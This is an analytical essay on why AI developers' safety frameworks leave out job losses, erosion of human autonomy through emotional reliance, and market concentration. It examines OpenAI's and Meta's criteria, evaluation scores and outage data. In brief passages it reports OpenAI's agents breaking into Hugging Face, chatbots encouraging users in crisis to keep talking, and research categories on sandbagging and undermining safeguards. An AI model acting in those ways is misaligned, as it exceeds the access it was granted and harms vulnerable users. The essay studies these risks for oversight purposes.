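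These results are compatible because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so their losses can be too small to notice in a national total. But it is still uncertain whether AI caused those losses. Most studies measure an occupation's exposure to AI rather than its actual use, because data on use by occupation are scarce. Many of the most exposed jobs are also in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which could also explain the losses. Controlling for shocks to individual firms removes some of this problem, though probably not all.

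Freelance markets reacted faster, perhaps because a client can stop commissioning work without laying anyone off. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

Whether productivity gains lead to job losses depends on demand. In most experiments in real workplaces, AI raised productivity on the tasks studied by 15% to 30%. Suppose a company has 100 customer support staff and each becomes 25% more productive. The company can now handle the same number of calls with 80 people. But if cheaper support brings in 25% more calls, it still needs all 100.

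All of this evidence covers 2025 or earlier, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They have become far more capable since, so the absence of a national effect in 2025 is weak evidence about the next few years. Economists disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people. Earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship for displaced workers, but many workers' real wages later rose strongly as demand grew for other kinds of labour. If AI could do that other work too, wages and employment might fall and stay low.

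### The criteria that OpenAI and Meta use

Meta published its criteria first, in February 2025. OpenAI adopted similar ones that April and added a separate requirement that the risk be measurable. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's criteria had partly informed its own. A risk must meet all of a company's criteria to qualify. The table paraphrases the versions in use in 2026.

| Criterion | OpenAI's definition | Meta's definition |
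|---|---|---|
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables | The same, with at least one threat scenario along the pathway that testers can simulate |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for the harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects |
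| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI | Nobody could do so with existing tools but without general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | The same |

Meta revised its framework in April 2026. Its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as significantly more rigorous. The new version keeps all four criteria but makes two changes that matter for job losses.

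The 2025 version, Meta (2025), required the outcome to be one that nobody could bring about "with existing tools and resources". As AI improves, it becomes one of those existing tools, so a harm that released models already cause might no longer have counted as new. The 2026 wording compares the outcome with a world that has no general-purpose AI. OpenAI avoids this problem by giving 2021 as an example baseline.

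The other change makes explicit that the framework doesn't cover catastrophic harms that "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Meta calls these harms serious and says it addresses them through other processes. It doesn't mention employment, but the description closely fits job losses.

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 criteria in September 2026. The revision it announced in August is meant to bring together safeguards for monitoring, alignment and security, none of which concerns how employers use a model that works properly.

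### Plausible, but hard to measure

Job losses meet OpenAI's plausibility criterion. A model could learn to do a job's tasks at lower cost, and employers who buy it would then hire fewer people. Economists dispute how often this will happen and how far new work will make up for it, but the criterion requires only an identifiable pathway.

Meta's version is more demanding because testers must be able to simulate a scenario. They can give a model a month of an accountant's work and compare the results, but they cannot simulate the later stages, where most of the harm happens: how thousands of accounting firms will respond, what their clients will do with the savings, and where the accountants will find other work.

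OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable raises the same difficulty more directly. Tests of models on real work tasks can indicate which occupations AI is likely to affect, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these tests may not reliably predict the effects on employment or wages. Even whether employment and wages will rise or fall can be unclear, because that depends on which tasks AI automates. When AI automates the more expert tasks in a job, the job requires less skill and more people can do it, so employment tends to rise while wages fall. When AI automates the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more skill, so wages tend to rise while employment falls. Two models with the same score on an accounting test could therefore have opposite effects on the number of accountants if they automate different tasks.

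A defender of tracking could answer that OpenAI asks only for tests that track the *potential* for harm. Its biological tests measure whether a model could help a terrorist make a weapon, not how many terrorists will try, and a test of office work could likewise measure whether a model could replace a clerk. But the office test would be weaker evidence of harm, because replacing a clerk with a model may help the economy, while helping a terrorist make a weapon is plainly harmful.

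OpenAI already measures how far its models could replace labour in one occupation, research engineering. Under its framework, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI measures this ability because faster AI research could outrun its safety work, not because research engineers might lose their jobs. Still, the standard shows that a developer can express a model's ability in terms of human work and attach safeguards to it, and OpenAI could write a similar standard for paralegals or translators.

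### Whether lost wages count as severe harm

OpenAI's dollar figure for severe harm is "hundreds of billions," which I take here to mean at least $200 billion. Employers in the United States pay well over $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. Using $12 trillion for a rough estimate, job losses would reach OpenAI's level of severity if they removed about 1.7% of American wages for one year. A smaller loss that continued for several years would also reach it if the years counted together, but OpenAI does not specify whether they do.

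With roughly 160 million employees earning $75,000 on average, a 2% loss of total pay is equivalent to 3.2 million people losing a full year's pay. If everyone who lost a job found an equally good one after six months, 6.4 million people would have to lose their jobs to produce the same loss. A 2% pay cut for everyone would also produce it, but would hurt each person far less.

The effects measured so far are much smaller. Suppose workers aged 22 to 25 make up one in twelve employees, a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, and they earn half the average wage. If the 13% decline in the payroll study were entirely a loss of jobs, it would remove about 0.1% of all wages, or $13 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of OpenAI's level. But the criterion is whether a plausible threat model could lead to severe harm, so the harm need not have happened yet. A loss of 2% is well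 within the range of outcomes that economists take seriously.

The calculation assumes that lost wages count as "economic damage", a term that OpenAI does not define. The best argument against counting them is that someone else usually receives the money. If a company replaces staff who cost $1 million a year with a model that costs $100,000, the staff lose $1 million, and the company, its customers and the AI developer gain most of it. Total output may stay the same or rise. Bengio and colleagues say that such a shift of earnings from workers to the owners of capital could increase inequality, which is different from a loss to the whole economy.

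Yet developers do count some losses that are gains for somebody else. Meta's framework lists "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations" through large-scale fraud, extortion and scams as a catastrophic outcome. A scam also moves money from one person to another, and the total harm comes from many victims who may each lose a modest amount. If Meta counts their losses, it cannot exclude lost wages merely because the money goes to someone else or because each loss is small. It would have to rely on the legal difference between theft and a lawful business decision, which doesn't reduce the worker's loss.

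On balance, lost wages should count as harm to workers, but a fair estimate of economic damage would subtract at least some of the gains. Job losses can therefore meet the severity criterion if OpenAI counts what workers lose, but may fail it if OpenAI counts only the net effect on the economy. OpenAI's framework is at least specific enough for people to argue about whether job losses qualify. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 developers, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions.

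OpenAI's framework for regulators sets a much lower figure, $1 billion, but makes it harder for wages to count because it refers to "property damages or losses arising from a single incident". Wages are not property in the ordinary sense, and job losses that result from millions of separate decisions by employers do not arise from a single incident. A loss 240 times the $1 billion figure could therefore fall outside the definition.

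### New, but neither sudden nor beyond remedy

Whether job losses are net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Mass unemployment can happen without AI, as it did when the United States lost more than eight million jobs in the recession that began in 2007. But no employer in 2021 could have bought software that wrote reports, translated contracts and answered customers for a small fraction of a salary. Both companies' definitions refer to the cost and scale of an outcome, so broad and cheap automation of office work probably qualifies. The definitions also mention a "threat actor", a term that doesn't fit an employer trying to reduce costs very well, but this is only one of several ways an outcome can be new.

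Job losses most clearly fail the last criterion because they are rarely instantaneous. Companies need time to buy AI, connect it to their systems and reorganise work around it. Some firms also shrink their workforce by hiring fewer people, which harms applicants who never learn that a job would have existed a few years earlier.

Job losses can also be remedied in ways that a pandemic might not be. Governments can pay benefits, change taxes, support training or create jobs. These remedies may work badly. Studies of retraining have had mixed results, and evidence on how to protect workers is limited. For a 55-year-old translator, the loss of a profession may be permanent in practice. But the criterion is whether *feasible* measures exist, and most economists would say they do, at least while AI leaves plenty of work for people. If AI came to do nearly all work more cheaply, finding another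 job would no longer be a remedy, and any remedy would depend on how governments distributed the proceeds.

The companies have been more flexible about timing with other risks. Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026 without predicting what harm would follow or when. It tracks the failure of specific control mechanisms, such as the ability to monitor a running model, and assumes that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" once people lost control. Meta could treat employment similarly by tracking an early event, such as a model becoming able to do a whole entry-level job. The comparison is limited because Meta defines loss of control as something people cannot feasibly reverse, which helps that risk meet Meta's criterion.

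OpenAI also has research categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not qualify for tracking. The current five are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Large-scale replacement of labour would fit this description, and OpenAI could add it without showing that the harm was sudden or easy to measure. The tracking criteria therefore explain why OpenAI does not track job losses, but not why it has left them out of the research categories.

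### An attempt at a threshold

A threshold for job losses could follow the same form as one for weapons. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a developer needs a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. If the first reaches a set level, the second must reach one too. For employment, the commitment might read as follows:

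*If a model can do 80% of the tasks in occupations that employ 5% of a country's workers, as well as an average employee and at lower cost, then the developer will not release it until safeguards keep the expected loss of wages below 1%.*

The condition is imperfect but workable. In OpenAI's GDPval test, released in 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work with that of human experts on tasks from 44 occupations. A developer could extend such a test and add the cost of running the model. The percentages would be somewhat arbitrary, as are the levels in many other thresholds.

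The commitment fails when the developer has to respond. To estimate the expected loss of wages, a developer would have to know who will adopt the model and what they will do with it. An employer could use it to dismiss half a department or to serve twice as many customers, or might not use it at all. The developer could restrict some uses in its terms of service, but it would seldom see employers' decisions about staff. For example, a law firm's requests to the model might not show that the firm had stopped recruiting trainees.

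It is also unclear what safeguards a developer could use. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen and still let it teach biology. No similar filter can separate harmful office work from useful office work, because the requests are identical. A lawyer who wants to finish early and a firm that has just dismissed a junior lawyer may both ask for the same draft contract. The developer could charge more, limit the number of customers or delay the release, but each of these would reduce the gains in productivity along with the harm to workers.

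Other developers' models create a further problem for the threshold. Suppose five companies each release a model that is strongest in a different field, such as software, translation or customer support, and each model removes 0.5% of wages. Every company stays below its limit of 1%, but together they remove 2.5%, or $300 billion a year in the American example, so the threshold is too weak. If the five models are instead equally good at the same work, a company that obeys the threshold by holding its model back will lose customers to the other four and barely reduce the total wage losses.

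Meta's change to its thresholds shows how much the wording matters. In 2025, Meta reserved its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If four rivals sold equivalent models, none of the five models could uniquely enable it. Since 2026, a model has reached the High level if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, and all five might meet that standard. The newer wording solves the problem of deciding which models are responsible, but one company holding back alone would be no more useful than before.

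Competition makes thresholds for weapons less effective too, since a terrorist refused by one model can try another. But a safeguard against weapons barely affects most customers, so a company can keep it whatever its rivals do. A company that refused to sell a model because it was good at office work would be giving up its main business.

Developers could instead tie the commitment to harm itself, for example by agreeing to slow the release of new models if the employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell 20% relative to others. They would then not need to predict what employers will do. But they would respond only after people had lost their jobs, and official data take months to appear. Economists would also disagree about how much of the fall was due to AI. No single developer could sensibly apply the rule alone, because the fall would reflect the effects of the whole industry,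 so a government or a group of companies would have to run it.

A more modest version could work for one company. The developer could keep the same condition and promise to publish the test results by occupation when a model met that condition, and to give governments several months' notice before release. This would give schools, unions and employment services information they now lack, and an outsider could easily check whether the company had kept its promise. It would not prevent any job losses, and rivals might still release first. Bengio and colleagues list pacing deployment among the technical measures researchers have proposed to give workers time to adapt, and advance notice would serve the same purpose.

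### Economic research outside the frameworks

Developers do study the effects of AI on work, but separately from their safety frameworks. For its Economic Index, launched in February 2025, Anthropic groups anonymised conversations with its model Claude by occupational task and distinguishes users who hand over a task from those who work on it with the model. This is evidence about actual use, which most employment studies lack.

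The index cannot show what happened to the workers, because a conversation in which a programmer hands Claude a task looks the same whether the programmer keeps the job, loses it or is promoted. The index also covers only Anthropic's customers. Researchers would have to link the data to payroll records to learn about employment, and Bengio and colleagues list the difficulty of making such links among the main gaps in the evidence.

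OpenAI has worked with economists to study how people use ChatGPT, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of that use by activity. This research gives OpenAI evidence of what people ask its models to do, and GDPval gives it evidence of what the models can do at work. A developer with both kinds of evidence is better placed than most governments to see which occupations will come under pressure next.

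Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a commitment that would require it to delay a release because of its findings on job losses. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models that reach a set level in a tracked category. Job loss is not a tracked category, so the framework would not apply if GDPval showed that a new model could replace most bookkeepers. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for employment, so the findings of its index would not require a delay either.

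OpenAI has described societal disruption, including inequality and social tension, as a safety problem. In a 2025 statement on safety and alignment, published shortly before the current version of its framework, the company named it as one of three ways advanced AI could go wrong, along with human misuse and misaligned AI. The framework's tracked categories cover dangers of the other two kinds but not societal disruption.

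OpenAI has since placed jobs under a separate heading from safety. Its public policy agenda from June 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) has one section on safety, which covers frontier models and young users, and another on "AI resilience in a changing world", which covers education, deepfakes and the transition for workers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards from training to deployment, and describes external deployment in terms of protecting against "misuse and misalignment at scale".

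The division makes some sense, because retraining programmes and unemployment benefits are matters for governments, and few people would want an AI company to decide how fast an economy should change. But companies still decide when to release their models. Meta notes that its final decisions on deployment "may also consider additional factors" beyond those its framework covers. A developer could therefore hold back a model because of its likely effect on employment, although none of these documents specifies how large that effect would have to be.

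## Human autonomy, which developers study outside their frameworks

Some risks to human autonomy are easier to test for than job losses, which developers can't predict by testing a single model. These risks begin in a conversation between one person and one model, and a developer can simulate that conversation before release. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to do this for every new model. But none of the 12 developers whose frameworks METR compared, including OpenAI, has made human autonomy a tracked category.

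### Fading skills, misplaced trust and attachment

Bengio and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the capacity for self-rule. People have it when they can set goals that reflect their own values and act on those goals, which takes understanding, planning and freedom from manipulation. AI could weaken autonomy by letting people's skills fade, encouraging them to trust its output too readily or making them emotionally dependent.

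The most concrete evidence on skills comes from medicine. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI dropped by 6% three months after they began working with AI support. Other things may also have changed in those months, so the study needs to be replicated. Another study, with 666 participants, found that heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, apparently because they left more of their thinking to the tools. But people who dislike mental effort may also be more likely to rely on AI in the first place.

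Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people annotated data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The effect of effort suggests that a product's design matters as well as its model's accuracy. If a program lets users accept an answer with one click but makes them fill in a form to change it, more errors will get through.

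AI companions are chatbots that engage users emotionally, often in the role of a friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use them were fun and curiosity, though some wanted company.

These harms happen to individuals, but they count as systemic in the Report's sense because they come from the ordinary use of AI by very large numbers of people. Bengio and colleagues also consider effects on society as a whole. For example, people with weaker judgement might be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, and many small losses of autonomy might together disrupt economic or political life. The Report calls these possibilities "highly speculative", and researchers do not yet have a method for detecting such effects.

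The term "structural" fits some of these harms better than others. Emotional dependence is hardly structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since one developer can reduce it considerably by retraining one popular model. Loss of skills is closer to a structural risk. A hospital that makes its doctors practise without AI may work more slowly than nearby hospitals, and a better model would only increase the temptation to stop practising.

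### What researchers know about dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and what they talked about, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less.

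This does not show that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of conversation, but participants largely decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Earlier research had found loneliness to be both a cause and an effect of problematic internet use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Other studies have had mixed results. Bengio and colleagues cite some in which chatbots reduced loneliness and one that found no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

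For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million real consumer interactions with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort someone's view of reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values.

About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers estimate that about 76,000, or roughly one in 1,300, would have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Software development made up about 40% of the interactions and carried little risk, so the rate in the other conversations must be higher than average. Signs that disempowerment had actually occurred were rarer, but researchers can learn little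 from a conversation about what the user did afterwards.

Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A company that judges its models by user approval could therefore make the problem worse and mistake the result for an improvement.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. The figure is uncertain because the behaviour is rare. As OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains, even an accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

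### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

Developers deal with this risk partly through written rules for their models. In October 2025, OpenAI made explicit in its Model Spec that models should support and respect users' relationships with other people. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its models were not allowed to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users OpenAI believed to be under 18, they also had to avoid romantic role play and could not present themselves as a substitute for real relationships.

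In the October 2025 statement, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its "standard set of baseline safety testing for future model releases". The test checks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It used more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because models were likely to handle them badly. Another language model graded the answers against OpenAI's policies.

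In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the version of GPT-5 from 15 August scored 50.7% and the version from 3 October scored 97.6%. Clinicians who reviewed answers in the same area also found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. But across OpenAI's mental health reviews, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts would dispute some of the grades.

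By August 2026 OpenAI was also using a harder test, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and responds to what it says. The grader checks every message the model writes, because some problems appear only after a long exchange. ChatGPT's default model from June scored 98.9% for emotional reliance on this test, while an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its replacements, scored 96.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The share of messages that broke the rules therefore rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI makes these conversations difficult on purpose, and the rates do not describe ordinary use.

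OpenAI described the two models as "largely comparable", apart from a statistically significant decline on self-harm, where the score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. It released the new model anyway, reporting that experiments with real users had found no increase in undesirable answers. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental health conversations. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both included simulated conversations about mental health and another test, MentalHealthBench.

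Outside testers have judged ChatGPT as a product much more harshly. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but this triggered no parental alerts. They also found that the chatbot kept inviting users in crisis to go on talking.

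OpenAI disputed the findings, saying the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). In OpenAI's own test for under-18s, 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on emotional reliance complied with the company's policies. Both sets of results could be accurate, because an answer can comply even if the product fails to alert a parent.

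### How the test differs from a tracked category

OpenAI tests for both emotional reliance and biological weapons, and publishes the results. The two differ mainly in what the company has promised to do about a bad result.

| Question | Biological and chemical capabilities | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark? | OpenAI, which defines two levels and publishes indicative scores for individual tests | OpenAI, which writes the policies behind the grades but has published no minimum score |
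| What follows a bad result? | Safeguards at the High level, and a halt to further development at Critical until protections are adequate | No stated consequence |
| What is public? | The commitment to test, the levels, the required response and a summary of results | The commitment to test and the scores |

The thresholds for tracked categories also leave room for judgement. On a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%, above OpenAI's 31% threshold for the High level. The model exceeded the High thresholds on two of four biological tests but not the other two. OpenAI treated it as High and applied the safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on such questions, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

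OpenAI says it tests for disallowed content without additional safeguards to make sure the model itself "meets our safety bar", but it does not give that bar as a number. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the 96.1% result for emotional reliance was a pass, a narrow pass or a failure that OpenAI chose to overlook.

Cohere's rule against significant declines from one version to the next is weak, but it would have been stricter here than OpenAI's approach. GPT-5.6 Sol might have passed on emotional reliance, since OpenAI did not report that decline as significant, but it would have failed on self-harm. Under Cohere's rule, OpenAI would then have had to correct the model before launch. Instead, it could rely on its experiments with users and on monitoring.

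Some of OpenAI's tests of behaviour are binding. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced what the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* calls "blocking alignment evaluations", which a model must go through before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. Like the test for emotional reliance, these examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. OpenAI could set a similar condition for releasing a chatbot.

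### Why measurement is only part of the explanation

OpenAI can use the same test to compare emotional reliance on successive models, but it does not track the risk. Developers therefore cannot be leaving risks of this kind out of their frameworks only because they are hard to measure.

OpenAI measures emotional reliance indirectly, by testing how the model behaves rather than whether users become dependent. A user might still grow attached to a model that follows every rule. But OpenAI's biological tests are indirect too. If an indirect measure is good enough to trigger safeguards against biological weapons, it could be good enough for emotional reliance.

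The difficulty of measurement better explains why the frameworks leave out the other risks to autonomy. A developer could test for automation bias by planting errors in a model's answers and counting how many people notice, much as Google tests manipulation on volunteers. But fading skills take longer to appear. The study of tumour detection covered three months, and OpenAI published safety results for new or updated models in August, September, October and November 2026, most recently in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Many of a model's users would have moved to another model before a similar study was finished.

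OpenAI's criteria are a more likely obstacle to tracking emotional reliance, since they require severe harm that is immediate or cannot be remedied. Dependence usually develops slowly, and a person may recover from it.

### The case for leaving it to product safety

This risk may belong under ordinary product safety. Frameworks are meant to prevent irreversible disasters, so developers have to act before anyone is hurt. With emotional reliance, a developer can watch for problems and correct the model while people are using it. OpenAI's score rose from 50.7% to 97.6% in seven weeks without a threshold. A rule that halted development would be disproportionate to most cases, and strict limits on warm or personal conversation might harm lonely people who benefit from it.

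These are good reasons to treat emotional reliance on chatbots differently from biological weapons. But companies in other industries seldom have sole charge of product safety. A carmaker, for example, cannot decide by itself which brakes are good enough to sell. OpenAI writes the policies on emotional reliance, designs the test, grades the answers and decides what to do about the score. It also has a commercial interest in people continuing to use ChatGPT. Anthropic's finding about user ratings suggests that customers may not counter that interest, because they may like conversations that are bad for them.

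OpenAI could make a firmer promise about emotional reliance without adding it to its framework. It could publish a minimum test score, have an outside group run the test, and commit not to make any model the default in ChatGPT until that model reached the score. This would not restrict research, and anyone could check whether the company had kept the promise.

Such a promise would not protect people's skills, which depend more on how they work than on how a chatbot talks to them. For skills, Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A hospital could have its doctors read some scans unaided every month, whichever model it used. The drills would take up some of the time that the AI was meant to save, so many hospitals might not bother.

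## Market concentration and dependence on a few models

Hospitals that are out of practice at working without AI are in more danger if they all use the same model, because one fault can affect them all at once. The 2025 edition covered this risk under "market concentration and single points of failure", a heading that the 2026 edition dropped. A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown disrupts the whole system. No developer tracks this risk in its framework, and one that did would have to count its own market success as a source of the risk.

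### How a few companies come to supply everyone

In the 2025 edition, Bengio explains that a leading model is very expensive to develop but costs very little to run for each additional question. A company with many customers can therefore spread the development cost over more users than a small rival can, and it collects more user data for training its next model. Successful small firms often become acquisition targets.

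The same few models support work in finance, health care and cybersecurity, so a security flaw in one of them could expose many banks and government agencies at once. The companies also share cloud suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled 67% of cloud computing when this edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared. The report found no established method for modelling how such a failure would spread.

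The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still mentions single points of failure, but lists them among the institutional challenges of managing risk. It adds that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

### Ten hospitals and one model

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten hospitals use the same model, the chance is 1%. The table shows two cases in between.

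| Arrangement | All ten fail | At least one fails | Hospital-days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | Practically never | 9.6% of days | 36.5 |
| Ten systems, with a tenth of each one's failures due to a common cause | Once in 2.7 years | 8.7% of days | 36.5 |
| Two independent models, five hospitals each | Once in 27 years | 2% of days | 36.5 |
| One shared model | Once in 100 days | 1% of days | 36.5 |

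The average loss is the same in every row, so a statistic on average reliability would not show the difference between them. If one hospital's system fails, that hospital can send patients to the other nine, but if all ten fail, the patients have nowhere to go. In the second row, the ten hospitals appear safe because they use ten suppliers, but a small common cause makes a joint failure a realistic prospect.

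Each hospital may still be right to choose the shared model. If the alternatives fail on 2% of days, switching to one doubles a hospital's own failures, while neighbouring hospitals get most of the benefit. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised a similar problem in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgements would.

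### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models fail on different occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether they do, using more than 350 models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

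The researchers also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% had none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. In a second simulation, firms had to fill their posts. When they all used the same model, the best applicants were less likely to find work, but people who did get offers tended to get several and could choose the job they preferred. Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies, because the models' accuracy helped more than their similarity hurt.

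*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also make similar errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this similarity may be an artefact, since the models had probably seen a few of the answers in training.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such results depend on how independence is defined. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest, the figure rises to 76% even if only the difficulty of the questions links their errors. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at *which* wrong answer the models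 choose, though they acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

The objection matters when judging whether more competition would help, because a wider choice of suppliers does not make hard questions easier. It matters less to a hospital looking for a backup model, which is of little use if it misreads the same difficult scans as the first, whatever the reason.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

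Service outages are the most visible form of shared failure. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the same morning. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Users in the United States filed more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT alone, according to *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026).

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the companies gave different explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed after about half an hour, though a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, lost some services for about three and a half hours after an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody had confirmed a common cause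 by the next day.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic, one of SpaceX's tenants, rents the Colossus 1 data centre, also in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. Whether or not this arrangement played a part in what happened in September, a business that keeps Grok as a backup for Claude may be relying on SpaceX's data centres for both.

The September outages ended within hours, and users noticed them immediately. A shared error in judgement could last much longer. If several popular models gave the same bad advice about a drug interaction, each would appear to confirm the others.

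### Who holds the market in 2026

Three companies receive nearly all the money that businesses spend on direct access to models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of this spending at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the percentage shares. The total for these three companies is 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier. A market is highly concentrated above 1,800 under the 2023 US merger guidelines. Models that anyone can download receive 4% of the spending but account for 19% of use, so spending shares somewhat overstate the concentration.

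Menlo invests in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, ranked the companies differently in an earlier survey. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. The survey covered 100 executives, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The two surveys used different measures at different times, but in both, a few companies have most of the market.

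Payment records give some idea of how many customers have an alternative. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of American businesses using the payments company Ramp paid for AI in October 2026, with 44.8% paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. At least 28.6% of the businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, therefore paid both companies. That is encouraging, although a firm that uses Claude for programming and ChatGPT for letters may not be able to swap them in an emergency.

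Estimates for consumers differ even more. ChatGPT had over 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported a much lower figure in June. None of these sources counts how many hospitals, banks or power companies would have to stop work if a particular model failed.

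### Why testing one model cannot reveal the risk

The danger of relying on a model depends on how many organisations use it, what they use it for and how quickly they could switch. This danger can rise while the model stays the same, for example when a rival closes or when a popular accounting program adopts the model for all its customers. Neither event would bring the model closer to a developer's capability thresholds, because a model performs the same on tests however many customers it has.

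A developer could still report useful facts:

- how many customers in each critical sector use each of its models
- how many of them have tried working with a backup
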